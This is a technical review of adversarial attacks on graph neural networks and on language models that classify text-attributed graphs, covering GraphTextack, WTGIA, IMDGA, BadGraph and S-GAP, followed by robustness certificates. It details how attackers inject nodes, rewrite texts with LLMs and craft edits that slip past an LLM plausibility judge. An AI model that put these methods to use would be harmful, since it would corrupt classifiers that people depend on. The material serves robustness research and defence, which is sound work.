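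$$F=\alpha\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_2|}\sum_{v\in\mathcal{N}_2}|C_v-C'_v|+\beta\,\mathrm{PR}(v').$$

The set $\mathcal{N}_2$ contains the nodes within two edges of the new node $v'$. $C_v$ is the model's highest class probability for node $v$ before the new node arrives, and $C'_v$ is that probability afterwards. $\mathrm{PR}(v')$ is the new node's PageRank, the share of time a random walker spends there when following edges and occasionally jumping to a random node. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance disrupting nearby nodes against giving the new node a central position in the graph.

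The best candidates then produce the next generation by crossover and mutation. Suppose one candidate links to papers 3, 8 and 12 with a text on neural networks, and another links to papers 5, 9 and 20 with a text on genetic algorithms. If crossover cuts both lists after the first entry, the child links to papers 3, 9 and 20 and takes its class from either parent at random. Mutation randomly changes the links, the class or both. After at most 50 generations, the attack adds the best candidate to the graph and starts searching for the next node.

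GraphTextack scores edges and features together, whereas Nettack and Metattack score one change at a time. It still chooses new nodes greedily, one by one, so it can miss nodes that do damage only as a group.

The fitness function only loosely tracks misclassification. If a node's probabilities for three classes go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the prediction changes but the highest probability doesn't, so the node adds nothing to the fitness. If they go to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 instead, the node adds 0.3, although the model predicts the same class with higher confidence.

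The search also measures how a trained model responds to the new node without retraining it, but the final test does retrain the model. In the Metattack experiments, most of the damage came through the retrained weights. Ma and colleagues use the fitness function because the attacker can't observe the effect of poisoning directly.

The attacker needs only predictions, but a large number of them. With 30 candidates and 50 generations, each new node can require up to 1,500 trials, or about 200,000 for the 135 nodes that make up 5% of Cora. Each trial requires predictions for a graph that already contains the candidate node. An attacker with a private copy of the system could get these easily, but one targeting a live website would presumably have to post and delete a great many trial nodes.

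### Accuracy with 5% new nodes

The main target model was One-for-All, which uses language-model embeddings to handle many kinds of graph with one network. Besides Cora and PubMed, the tests used WikiCS (Wikipedia pages), ogbn-arxiv (papers) and part of ogbn-products (Amazon products that people buy together). The preferential attack in the table is a simple baseline that links new nodes to existing nodes with probability proportional to how many neighbours the existing nodes have. G²A2C, a competing attack, uses reinforcement learning to learn where to inject nodes.

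| Dataset | New nodes | No attack | Preferential | GraphTextack | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 135 | 80.95% | 72.39% | 62.02% | Nettack, 62.59% |
| PubMed | 986 | 71.65% | 50.97% | 42.05% | WTGIA, 43.10% |
| WikiCS | 585 | 76.31% | 69.95% | 61.35% | WTGIA, 60.95% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 8,467 | 75.44% | 69.27% | 66.61% | G²A2C, 66.67% |
| ogbn-products | 2,701 | 83.51% | 75.29% | 69.05% | GANI, 69.51% |

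These drops are substantial, but much of the damage doesn't depend on a clever search. The preferential attack alone accounts for 21 of the 30 points lost on PubMed and 6 of the 9 lost on ogbn-arxiv. The attack also adds many nodes, and few people could add 8,467 fake papers to a citation database unnoticed.

GraphTextack beat the strongest rival by about one point on PubMed and by less elsewhere, except on WikiCS, where it came second. The standard deviations over five runs range from 0.2 to 1.3 points, so most of these gaps are too small to rank the attacks with confidence. Across the tests with 1%, 3% and 5% new nodes, GraphTextack did the most damage in 12 of 15 comparisons. WTGIA beat it on WikiCS at both 3% and 5%, and PSO, another population-based search, beat it narrowly on ogbn-products at 1%. Ma and colleagues also had to adapt several rivals to conditions they weren't designed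 for, including Nettack and AFGSM, which attack single targets, and TDGIA, which attacks after training.

The second target model was a GCN that used embeddings from the language model e5-large-v2. With 5% new nodes, its accuracy fell from 79.98% to 55.64% on Cora and from 69.53% to 56.46% on ogbn-arxiv. GraphTextack did the most damage in 14 of 25 comparisons against this model. Its reported average rank is the best on every dataset, but the ranks for WikiCS can't be right, because WTGIA has an average rank of 8.4 despite coming first or second at every budget.

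The PubMed results are also inconsistent. The main results give One-for-All an accuracy of 71.65% before the attack, but an appendix gives 76.23% for apparently the same model and data. GraphTextack's drop is 29.6 points from the lower figure and 34.2 from the higher one. If the lower figure is right, the best text-only attack would, oddly, have raised accuracy slightly, to 71.78%. For the second model, the two PubMed figures are 80.03% and 74.38%. The comparisons between attacks may still hold, but the size of the drop on PubMed is uncertain by about five points.

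### WTGIA: new nodes with newly written text

WTGIA, the rival that won on WikiCS, generates new text instead of borrowing features from existing nodes. In *Intruding with Words*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) first place the edges with an existing injection method, such as TDGIA. A gradient method then picks a limited number of harmful words for each new node, and the attack prompts a language model to write a passage containing them. If the passage leaves some words out, the attack prompts the model to correct it. Ma and colleagues call WTGIA text-only in one place and multi-modal in another. The second description fits better, since WTGIA also has to choose edges.

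Lei and colleagues also worked out how far a new node can resemble its target and still do harm. Suppose the target contains $k$ words, the new node contains $m$, and a defender removes edges between nodes whose cosine similarity is not above $c$. If the two nodes share $a$ words, their similarity is $a/\sqrt{mk}$, so the number of foreign words can be at most

$$\left\lfloor m-c\sqrt{mk}\right\rfloor.$$

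With $k=16$, $m=25$ and $c=0.18$, the new node needs to share only four words with the target to pass the similarity test. An attacker who controls both the edge and the text can therefore choose the other 21 words to mislead the model.

A more serious obstacle is that the attacker doesn't know how the defender will turn text into numbers. Lei and colleagues chose WTGIA's words for a model that only records which words occur. In one test on Cora, the attack lowered that model's accuracy from 86.48% to 48.32%. When the defender used embeddings from a language model called GTR instead, the same kind of attack lowered accuracy from 87.19% to only 78.15%.

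Asking a language model directly for confusing or off-topic papers worked even less well. On Cora, with GTR embeddings, the best version left accuracy at 80.78%, while an attacker who could set the embeddings freely lowered it to 31.14%. Most of those harmful embeddings don't correspond to any readable text. GraphTextack avoids this problem because its embeddings come from real texts and it queries the actual target, but it can't use features more harmful than those already in the data.

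Injection is also limited because new nodes can't affect a classifier that ignores neighbours. Lei and colleagues found that a language model reading only a paper's own text classified 89.80% of PubMed papers correctly without any training examples. A defender could switch to such a model whenever the graph seemed unreliable.

### How much the combination adds

Ma and colleagues motivate their attack by showing that One-for-All withstands attacks on text or edges alone fairly well. They tested One-for-All against three attacks that edit the existing texts and against PRBCD, the gradient-based structure attack mentioned earlier, which needs access to the model's weights.

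| Dataset | No attack | Best text-only attack | PRBCD, 5% of edges | GraphTextack, 5% new nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.95% | 74.36% | 74.75% | 62.02% |
| PubMed | 76.23% | 71.78% | 65.04% | 42.05% |
| WikiCS | 76.31% | 74.34% | 67.38% | 61.35% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 75.44% | 72.13% | 72.38% | 66.61% |
| ogbn-products | 83.51% | 75.45% | 77.85% | 69.05% |

GraphTextack does more damage than either in every row, but the attacks differ in too many other ways to show that combining text and edges is the reason. The text attacks make small edits to existing texts and PRBCD changes existing edges, whereas GraphTextack adds nodes. The budgets differ too. If the 5% of new nodes have as many neighbours on average as the old ones, they add edges equal to about 10% of the original number, twice what PRBCD may change.

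A fair test would keep GraphTextack's search, queries and number of new nodes the same, but optimise only the edges or only the class. Neither the main paper nor its appendix includes this test. The synergy lemma can't replace it, because the lemma assumes the interaction that the test would measure.

The adapted versions of Nettack and TDGIA come closest. Both add the same number of nodes as GraphTextack and sample their features from existing nodes, so they optimise only the edges. With 5% new nodes, the better of the two left One-for-All's accuracy 0.15 to 1.32 points higher than GraphTextack did, depending on the dataset. The choice of features isn't the only cause of this difference, because the attacks use different search methods and Nettack relies on a surrogate. Still, the small gap suggests that choosing the class adds little once the attacker has chosen good edges.

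This is consistent with the AFGSM test, in which features mattered a great deal. AFGSM picks individual words to push one target toward one rival class, whereas GraphTextack picks only a class for the text and is designed to cause errors of any kind. On Cora, a text from a random class will usually differ in subject from neighboring papers, so it is already fairly harmful.

The paper's ablation removes other parts of the method. These are the results on WikiCS:

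| Version | Accuracy, 1% new nodes | Accuracy, 5% new nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Full GraphTextack | 71.69% | 61.35% |
| Without crossover | 73.50% | 64.42% |
| Without mutation | 73.39% | 65.19% |
| Without the shift in predictions | 73.77% | 66.83% |
| Without PageRank | 71.92% | 61.97% |

The shift in predictions matters most. Without it, only PageRank guides the search, and PageRank doesn't depend on features, so the class of each new node is effectively random. The search also loses its only measure of harm and can't identify damaging edges, so this result can't replace the missing edge-only test.

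Removing PageRank has little effect on WikiCS at these two budgets. Across all 15 tests on Cora, WikiCS and ogbn-arxiv, removing it weakened the attack by 0.8 points on average, compared with 3.7 for removing the shift in predictions. The attack lost about three points on Cora and WikiCS at 3% new nodes but improved slightly in three other tests. A small effect is expected because, in a graph whose edges have no direction, a node's PageRank depends mostly on how many edges it has, so candidates with the same number of edges score about the same regardless of which nodes they connect to.

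## Attacks that edit text and edges in graphs read by language models

GraphTextack never edits a text, because each new node borrows the embedding of an existing one. An attacker who wants to alter a paper already in the graph has to change its words. If $t_u$ is the text of node $u$ and $\psi$ is the language model that encodes it, the feature change becomes

$$\Delta X_u=\psi(t'_u)-\psi(t_u).$$

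The attacker picks the new text $t'_u$ rather than setting the feature vector directly. With Cora's original features, Nettack can score the deletion of a word with a single multiplication. But replacing "risk" with "cost" in text read by a language-model encoder shifts the whole embedding slightly, by an amount that depends on the rest of the sentence. The attacker therefore has to run each candidate text through the encoder or a stand-in for it. The text must also read naturally, and Lei and colleagues found with WTGIA that this requirement rules out most of the embeddings that would do the most harm.

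Text is often easier to change than edges, and some attacks change only text. In *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) hid a trigger by editing only the training texts. Three recent attacks, IMDGA, BadGraph and S-GAP, change both text and edges.

### Where the language model sits

In many systems the language model only supplies features, and a graph neural network makes the prediction. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) describes three ways to produce them. A large model can write an explanation of each paper, which a smaller model then encodes along with the original text. A large model can also produce the embedding directly, or developers can fine-tune a smaller model on the dataset. In all three cases, the network still averages $X$ over neighbours, so the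 earlier formulas apply.

In other systems, the language model itself predicts the class. The simplest version puts the target's text and its neighbours' texts into a prompt. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *TrustGLM*, tested more elaborate versions, in which a graph encoder turns the neighbourhood into embeddings and a trained layer converts these into input for the language model. These systems have no fixed matrix $\hat{A}$ that sets each neighbour's weight, so the language model may rely heavily on the neighbours or almost ignore them.

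"Graph-LLM" in the IMDGA paper means a graph network with language-model features. It is easily confused with "GraphLLM" in TrustGLM and S-GAP, which means a language model that makes the prediction.

Language models that make predictions on graphs vary a lot in how much they use the edges. On PubMed, word substitutions cut GraphPrompter's accuracy from 94.35% to 72.17%, while Nettack's edge changes left it at 94.14%. On a graph of Amazon products, LLaGA's accuracy fell from 73.08% to 45.71% under word substitutions and to 30.16% under Nettack. The comparison favours the text attacks, which could query the target model, whereas Zhang and colleagues computed the edge changes on a surrogate GCN to save money. They describe LLaGA as dependent on text in one passage and on the graph in another, but their results suggest that it depends on both.

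### IMDGA: change the words, then cut edges if that fails

*Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents IMDGA, an evasion attack on graph networks that use language-model features. The attacker sees the model's predicted probabilities but not its weights.

The attack begins by estimating how much each word matters. Suppose a title contains "neural" and "network". Hiding either word lowers the score of the right class by 0.1, because the other still gives the topic away, but hiding both lowers it by 0.5. Testing words one at a time would value each at 0.1. IMDGA uses Shapley values, which average a word's effect over every order in which the words could disappear. Each word is worth 0.1 if it goes first and 0.4 if it goes second, so its value is 0.25. For a text with a set $\mathcal{W}$ of $m$ words, the formula is

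$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\mathcal{W}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\left[f(S)-f(S\cup\{i\})\right],$$

where $S$ is the set of words already hidden and $f(S)$ adds up the model's scores for the target and its neighbours. The number of possible sets doubles with every extra word, so the attack samples them.

A masked language model, which predicts missing words from their context, then proposes replacements for the most important words. IMDGA tries each replacement and measures the gap between the two highest class probabilities, again summed over the target and its neighbours. Fan and colleagues explain that a small gap marks a vulnerable prediction, yet their algorithm picks the replacement with the largest gap, with extra weight if the prediction has changed. A large gap helps the attacker after the prediction has changed, because the model is then confidently wrong. Before the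 prediction changes, the rule would favour words that leave the model most certain of the right class, so the published formula is probably missing a sign.

IMDGA edits edges only if the new text has failed to change the target's class. It scores nodes by how uncertain their predictions are, how strongly the target's features influence them and how few neighbours they have. It then uses Shapley values to evaluate the edges around the highest-scoring nodes and deletes those that most support the current prediction. Because the edge stage starts from the edited text, IMDGA can adapt its edge deletions to the text edits but not the reverse.

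The influence score is a derivative of the network's internal values, so an attacker who sees only outputs can't calculate it directly. The attacker could get it from a trained surrogate or approximate it with random-walk probabilities, as in the earlier feature attack on 1% of the nodes.

In the main tests, the attacker could change 30% of a target's words. The accuracy of a GCN using features from the encoder Sentence-BERT fell from 82.14% to 61.51% on Cora, and the attack succeeded on 95.19% of targets. The attack targeted about 270 papers, 10% of the graph. Even if all of them were in the test set of about 2,170 papers, they could account for only 12.5 points of the 20.6-point drop. The rest must come from papers the attack didn't target, which is plausible because it chooses words partly for their effect on neighbours. On PubMed, with 500 targets among nearly 20,000 papers, accuracy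 fell from 82.31% to 77.62%. On the much larger ogbn-arxiv, the success rate was only 47.82%.

The ablation, on 100 targets per dataset, includes a version that changes only text:

| Dataset | Success, text only | Success, text and then edges | Share of the remaining targets that the edge stage flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 66.12% | 91.78% | 76% |
| Citeseer | 62.47% | 94.86% | 86% |
| PubMed | 59.21% | 85.47% | 64% |

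The last column follows from the other two. Deleting edges clearly helps, but Fan and colleagues didn't test it with the original text, so nobody knows how many of these targets would have changed class without the new words. The edits to text and edges probably interact. In one layer of a GCN, a paper with four neighbours has a weight of one fifth in its own average. Deleting two of its edges raises that weight to one third, so the same change of wording counts for two thirds more.

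The edge limit also matters here. Fan and colleagues considered deleting up to six edges but don't state the number they used in the main tests. In their data, papers have an average of 3.9 neighbours in Cora and 2.65 in Citeseer, so six deletions could disconnect many targets from the graph and leave the GCN to classify them by their edited text.

### BadGraph: text and edge changes that favour the same wrong class

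*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BadGraph, an attack that needs no answers from its target, unlike IMDGA, which needs a long series of them. BadGraph changes the graph at test time without knowing the target's design, weights or encoder, and the same altered graph is meant to work against both graph networks and language models.

The attacker trains their own graph encoder and uses its embeddings to find the five nodes least similar to the target. A language model, DeepSeek-V3 in the main tests, then compares the target with its neighbours and with these five candidates. The attack deletes the target's edge to the most closely related neighbour and adds an edge to the least related candidate, which Chen and colleagues call the influencer. In one example, a paper on separating mixed signals gains a link to a paper on type inheritance in genetic programming.

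To change the text, the language model picks out a keyword that indicates the same influencer's category, then rewrites the target's text to include the keyword and suit that category while keeping some of the original words. The attack therefore deletes one edge, adds another and rewrites the text for each target. This takes two queries to the language model and costs about \$0.0009 per node, excluding the cost of training the encoder.

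Chen and colleagues tested text-only and edge-only versions on every target. The table gives accuracy on the targeted nodes, which for graph networks is the average over six networks with Sentence-BERT features.

| Dataset and target | No attack | Text only | Edges only | Both | Sum of separate drops | Drop from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, graph networks | 86.74% | 77.01% | 77.02% | 51.07% | 19.45 | 35.67 |
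| ogbn-arxiv, graph networks | 68.56% | 66.03% | 62.14% | 54.60% | 8.95 | 13.96 |
| ogbn-products, graph networks | 87.22% | 85.08% | 81.35% | 73.97% | 8.01 | 13.25 |
| Cora, DeepSeek-V3 | 71.85% | 25.55% | 67.03% | 17.03% | 51.12 | 54.82 |
| ogbn-arxiv, DeepSeek-V3 | 64.60% | 44.30% | 55.55% | 22.90% | 29.35 | 41.70 |
| ogbn-products, DeepSeek-V3 | 77.10% | 60.20% | 75.20% | 55.80% | 18.80 | 21.30 |
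| Cora, Mistral-7B | 43.70% | 21.11% | 38.51% | 16.29% | 27.78 | 27.41 |

The joint attack was the most damaging in every row. Chen and colleagues also report results for each combination of five graph networks, three kinds of features and the three datasets. In all 45 combinations, the joint drop is larger than the two separate drops added together, by between 0.5 and 22.9 points. Among language models, this excess is missing for Mistral-7B on Cora and on ogbn-arxiv, where Mistral classified only 9.3% of papers correctly before the attack, so its accuracy couldn't fall much further.

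The paper's headline figure, a 76.3% fall in DeepSeek's accuracy on Cora, is relative to its starting accuracy. The accuracy fell by 54.8 percentage points, to 17.03%. Using DeepSeek as both attacker and target doesn't seem to explain the size of the fall, since an attack written by a LLaMA model reduced its accuracy to the same level.

Chen and colleagues put the excess down to synergy between text and edges. To test this, they kept both kinds of change but used different influencers for the text and the edge. These are the drops on Cora with Sentence-BERT features, in percentage points:

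| Graph network | Sum of separate drops | Both, different influencers | Both, same influencer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 16.00 | 23.18 | 31.11 |
| R-GCN | 15.25 | 15.70 | 30.66 |
| GIN | 17.70 | 14.66 | 38.66 |
| GraphSAGE | 37.55 | 23.41 | 46.07 |
| TAGCN | 14.14 | 11.11 | 37.03 |

This comparison is the best evidence in the three papers that coordination matters, because the attacker makes the same kinds of change in both versions. Using different influencers weakened the attack by 8 to 26 points. With GIN, GraphSAGE and TAGCN, the mismatched attack did less damage than the two separate drops combined.

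The interaction term probably has little to do with it. BadGraph deletes one of the target's edges and adds another, so the target's edge count and the weight of its own text in one GCN layer stay the same. If the attacker hasn't also changed the new neighbour's text, the interaction term for that layer is exactly zero. In a two-layer GCN, the weight can change only if the old and new neighbours have different edge counts.

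The class boundary is a better explanation. Suppose the correct class scores 1.0 and two wrong classes, B and C, both score 0. If the new edge and the new text each add 0.6 to B, then B reaches 1.2 and the model predicts B. If the text adds 0.6 to C instead, B and C both reach only 0.6 and the prediction stays correct. The effects on the scores simply add up in both cases, but a shared influencer makes them add up for the same wrong class.

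On Cora, changing the edges that the language model chose lowered accuracy about as much as changing edges at random. Across the six networks, accuracy was 77.02% under BadGraph's edge-only version and 76.93% under the random baseline. The edge changes lowered accuracy much more when the text supported the same class.

The test may be counting reasonable answers as errors, which is a serious problem. For Cora and ogbn-arxiv, Chen and colleagues used only the papers' titles as text, so rewriting a title replaces everything the model can read about the paper itself. The attack rewrites the title to suit another category. A reader shown only the new title might well choose that category too, which would make DeepSeek's answer a reasonable one. Nettack's larger budgets raise the same concern, because enough false edges could change a node's correct class. It's worse here because one rewritten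 title may be enough.

### S-GAP: one plan for both changes, and no queries

*S-GAP* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attacks language models that make the prediction themselves. The attacker sees the graph and the training labels but can't query the target. Instead, the attacker tests changes on a surrogate graph neural network, hoping they will also work on the language model, which is a very different kind of model.

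S-GAP starts each attack with a short written plan for which meaning to keep from the target and which misleading meaning to introduce. For a paper on neural networks, the plan might keep the application and bring in genetic algorithms. S-GAP then uses the plan to change both the text and the edges, so the new words should make a new link look justified. BadGraph instead coordinates the two changes by choosing a node first.

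Three language-model agents share the work. The first writes the plan. The second turns it into several complete sets of changes, with new edges leading only to nodes whose texts are unlike the target's, and scores each set by

$$J=f_{\text{sur}}(\mathcal{G},v)_{c}-f_{\text{sur}}(\mathcal{G}',v)_{c}.$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ and $\mathcal{G}'$ are the original and altered graphs, $v$ is the target and $c$ is the class the surrogate originally predicted for $v$. $J$ therefore measures how much confidence the surrogate loses in that prediction. The third agent reviews the scores, writes feedback for the planner and decides whether to revise the plan, try more changes or stop. Because the attack scores complete sets of changes, it can find text and edge changes that only work together.

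Li and colleagues also prove that, if the language model can write any text, a plan exists for every permitted set of changes within the pool of candidate nodes. A plan therefore exists for the best attack in that pool, but the proof does not guarantee that the agents will find it.

The same kind of plan can guide an injection or a modification. In an injection, the attack writes one new node for each target and gives that node at most two edges. In a modification, the attack revises the target's text, keeping it sufficiently similar to the original, and adds or removes at most two of the target's edges.

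The tests used LLaGA, RGLM and TEA-GLM, three language models that take graph information as part of their input. Li and colleagues report success rates on targets that each model had classified correctly before the attack. Modification succeeded on 41% of these targets on average across four datasets, lowering accuracy on them from 100% to 59%. Injection succeeded on only 4.6%. S-GAP beat every rival in all 24 comparisons, with an average lead over the strongest rival of 12.78 points for modification but only 1.25 for injection.

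Injection leaves the target paper's text intact, which probably explains most of the gap. Two links to a new node have little effect if the language model can still read what the paper is about.

Li and colleagues tested text-only and edge-only versions of the modification attack. They also tested a version that edits both text and edges but generates the edits directly from the target's context, without a plan.

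| Success rate | Text only | Edges only | Both, without a plan | S-GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, LLaGA | 15.48% | 27.10% | 23.23% | 44.95% |
| Cora, RGLM | 16.81% | 15.34% | 22.06% | 49.16% |
| Cora, TEA-GLM | 41.71% | 8.29% | 26.59% | 50.73% |
| PubMed, LLaGA | 16.54% | 13.59% | 22.44% | 49.01% |
| PubMed, RGLM | 21.44% | 4.96% | 19.89% | 47.76% |
| PubMed, TEA-GLM | 38.62% | 0.67% | 27.65% | 56.89% |

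The full attack beat the better single-channel version by 9 to 32 points. It also beat the sum of the two single-channel results in every row, though on Cora only by 0.7 points for TEA-GLM and 2.4 for LLaGA. Without a plan, the attack that changed both inputs did worse than the better single-channel version in four of the six rows, so changing both inputs was clearly not enough by itself. Some of that loss may come from worse text or worse edges rather than a mismatch between them, because the plan also guides each change separately.

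Ma and colleagues found much the same when they combined separately designed attacks in their tests of language-model features. They poisoned the edges with Metattack and then added one of three text attacks. Adding typing errors slightly raised accuracy in six of twelve cases. Adding paraphrases strengthened the attack more. On PubMed, with features from a fine-tuned E5-Large model, it lowered a GCN's accuracy from 84.71% to 77.08%. On Cora, the same combination lowered it only from 80.60% to 80.32%.

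### Which input the target relies on

| | IMDGA | BadGraph | S-GAP, modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the prediction | Graph network | Graph network or language model | Language model |
| Access to the target | Predicted probabilities | None | None |
| Text change | Up to 30% of words | Rewritten title or product name | Similar revised text |
| Edge change | Deletions, if text fails | One deletion, one addition | At most two changes |
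| How text and edges are matched | Edges chosen after text | Same influencer | Same written plan |
| Single-channel tests | Text only | Text only, edges only | Text only, edges only |

In all three cases, the joint attack did more damage than the versions that edited only text or only edges. But none of the comparisons gave the attacks the same total budget, so some of the gain comes from making more changes. A test of this for BadGraph would give the edge-only attacker extra edge changes in place of the rewritten title, and let the text-only attacker also rewrite something else, such as a neighbour's title.

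Whether text or edge changes do more damage depends heavily on the target model. On Cora, BadGraph's text changes cost DeepSeek 46.3 points and its edge changes 4.8, whereas graph networks with Sentence-BERT features lost 9.7 points to each. S-GAP's text-only version was about five times as successful as its edge-only version against TEA-GLM on Cora, but the edge-only version did better against LLaGA. In the same S-GAP tests, Nettack's edge changes made LLaGA misclassify 38.28% of Cora targets, twice BadGraph's 19.14%. A well-chosen attack on edges alone can therefore beat one that changes both text and edges if the target model relies enough on edges.

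Graph networks also differ in how well they withstand these attacks. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own features separate from the average over its neighbours, a design proposed earlier as a remedy for false edges. Ma and colleagues found it the most robust of three networks when they poisoned the edges. But the design doesn't protect against changes to the text. BadGraph's text-only version cut GraphSAGE's accuracy on Cora from 86.00% to 64.30%, while the GCN fell only from 87.11% to 80.15%. When BadGraph changed both text and edges, GraphSAGE did worst of the five networks, at 39.93%. GraphSAGE also lost more accuracy than the GCN when BadGraph changed only edges, so its separate features don't fully explain its weakness.

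Better text features also make text changes more damaging relative to edge changes. With features from TAPE, in which GPT-3.5 writes explanations that a smaller model encodes, BadGraph's text changes did 11.3 points of damage on ogbn-arxiv and its edge changes did 5.1. With Sentence-BERT features, the edge changes did more damage. A network that gets more information from the text relies less on the neighbours, so misleading text harms it more.

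### How the authors judged whether anyone would notice

Fan and colleagues evaluated the text IMDGA produced on Cora. Its cosine similarity to the original was 0.955. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 197 under GPT-2, compared with 498 to 638 for three competing text attacks. Three trained students rated its language quality 3.57 out of 5 and rated the other attacks between 3.25 and 3.49.

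These comparisons show that IMDGA produces better-written text than its rivals, but there are no scores for the original texts to compare against. The students also judged only fluency and grammar, not whether the text had been tampered with or still made technical sense. In one published example, "inverse decision problems" becomes "opposite decision problems", which is grammatical but would look odd to a specialist.

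For the edges, Fan and colleagues compared the distributions of edge counts and of similarity between neighbours before and after the attack, and found that they almost coincided. Chen and colleagues used similar measures for BadGraph. On ogbn-arxiv, attacking 1,500 targets changed the average similarity across edges from 0.8184 to 0.8181. That attack changed about 3,000 of the 1,166,243 edges, so the average would have barely moved even if every new edge had been implausible. A moderator checking one paper would see one or two strange links among a handful of real ones. Chen and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rate the rewritten titles.

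Jo and colleagues propose that a good measure should force the attacker to choose between doing damage and staying hidden, which an average over a whole large graph doesn't do.

S-GAP's test comes closer because it checks each changed edge. A language model reads the texts at both ends and rates the connection from 1 to 6, with 5 and 6 counting as highly plausible. On Cora, 66.88% of genuine edges were rated highly plausible, compared with 69.43% of S-GAP's edges in the injection attack and 44.92% in the modification attack. Under modification, the share was 41.61% for BadGraph and 4.89% for Nettack. On PubMed, S-GAP was only slightly ahead of BadGraph under modification, at 46.90% compared with 46.53%.

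A weakness of this score is that the judge reads text S-GAP wrote to make its edges look reasonable. Language models both write and judge the text, and Li and colleagues report no human ratings alongside the judge's. Rewriting a paper to fit a new link may also make its genuine links look wrong, but the score wouldn't reflect this because the judge rates only the edges that the attacker changed.

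Li and colleagues also undid every edge change that the judge had rated 1 or 2, while keeping the new text. S-GAP retained at least 85% of its success rate. A real defender wouldn't know which edges the attacker had changed and would have to apply the same rule to genuine edges. On Cora, the judge rated a third of the genuine edges below high plausibility.

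## Guarantees that hold when features and edges both change

Every accuracy figure so far depends on how well the attacker searched. In the EvA tests, a better search did far more damage with the same budget, so a defender who tried only gradient attacks would have overestimated the model's robustness. The problem is worse for joint attacks, where having more possible changes to choose from may have led Metattack's greedy search to make worse choices.

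A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated budget can change a prediction, including perturbations that no existing attack would find. Attacks give an upper bound on a model's worst-case accuracy, and certificates for correct predictions give a lower bound. A prediction without a certificate may still be safe, because the proof method may be too weak to certify it.

### A vote over noisy copies of the graph

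*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) bases its certificate on randomised smoothing. The defender makes many noisy copies of the graph by flipping entries of $A$ and $X$ at random, runs the model on each copy and takes the majority prediction. From a million copies, the defender calculates a lower limit $q$ on the winning class's share of the vote, with 99% confidence. The defender then works out how many changes to the graph are too few to overturn that majority.

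The calculation is simplest if the noise only deletes entries, each with probability $p$. Suppose an attacker deletes $r$ words. In a fraction $p^r$ of the noisy copies of the original graph, the noise has deleted the same $r$ words, and these copies look exactly like noisy copies of the attacked graph. At most a share $1-q$ of all votes are wrong. In the worst case, every wrong vote falls among these copies, so the share of wrong votes on the attacked graph is at most $(1-q)/p^r$. The majority survives if this is below one half:

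$$p^r>2(1-q).$$

With $p=0.8$ and $q=0.99$, the prediction is safe against any 17 deletions.

Additions are harder to cover. If the attacker adds $r$ words, the noise removes all of them in only a fraction $p^r$ of the copies. Every other copy contains a word that no noisy copy of the original could contain. The defender has no evidence of how the model votes on those copies, so has to count their votes as wrong. The majority is then guaranteed to hold only if $p^rq>\frac12$. For $p=0.8$, this allows at most three additions, even if the vote is unanimous ($q=1$).

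Noise that also adds entries gives the defender some evidence about such copies. The calculation then groups the copies by how many of the attacker's $r$ entries the noise flipped. All copies in a group have the same ratio between their probabilities under the two graphs, so the defender can find the worst case by going through the groups in order of that ratio. There are only $r+1$ groups, however large the graph is.

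Flipping every entry with the same probability would ruin the graph, though. On Cora-ML, a flip probability of 1% would give each paper about 28 random edges, compared with about six real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore delete existing entries with probability $p_-$ and add new ones with a much smaller probability $p_+$. They compared several settings for changes to a GCN's features. The table gives the largest number of changes covered, averaged over nodes:

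| Noise on the features | Words deleted | Words added |
|---|---|---|
| $p_-=0.1$, $p_+=0.1$ | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| $p_-=0.6$, $p_+=0.01$ | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| $p_-=0.8$, $p_+=0.01$ | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| $p_-=0.8$, $p_+=0$ | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The guarantees in each column apply only if the attacker makes no changes of the other kind. The numbers are totals for the whole graph, so a guarantee against ten deletions covers ten words deleted from the target paper, ten from its neighbours, or ten split between them.

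### Separate noise for edges and features

The simplest joint certificate treats $A$ and $X$ as one long list of entries with a single pair of flip probabilities. This works poorly because $A$ is sparser than $X$. In Cora-ML, a 1% chance of adding an entry gives a paper about 28 extra edges and 28 extra words, but the paper starts with about 51 words and far fewer edges. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore give each matrix its own probabilities, and the budget has four radii: edges added, edges deleted, words added and words deleted.

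The groups of noisy copies now come in pairs, one count for the flipped edges and one for the flipped words. Their number is

$$(r^A_{\text{add}}+r^A_{\text{del}}+1)(r^X_{\text{add}}+r^X_{\text{del}}+1).$$

If all four radii are 10, there are 441 groups, compared with 41 for a single list. If they are all 100, there are 40,401, which a computer can still handle. Adding a third kind of input, such as edge attributes, also with radii of 100, would raise the total to about 8.1 million.

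In the joint test on Cora-ML, the noise deleted 40% of the edges and 60% of the words, and filled two in every 100,000 empty entries of each matrix. With so few additions, the simple rule for deletions still nearly holds, and for combined deletions it becomes

$$0.4^{\,r^A_{\text{del}}}\times0.6^{\,r^X_{\text{del}}}>2(1-q).$$

For a prediction with $q=0.99$, this gives the following limits:

| Edges deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
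|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most word deletions also covered | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Changing one edge uses up as much of the guarantee as changing about 1.8 words. This ratio comes from the noise the defender chose and doesn't measure how much damage an edge change does. The calculation also treats the model as a black box, so it covers any interaction between edges and words without measuring it.

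Bojchevski and colleagues describe the joint guarantees as slightly worse than those for one input. Adding noise to a second input makes wrong votes more likely, which lowers $q$. If $q$ fell from 0.99 to 0.98, for example, the guarantee for edge deletions alone would cover up to three deletions instead of four.

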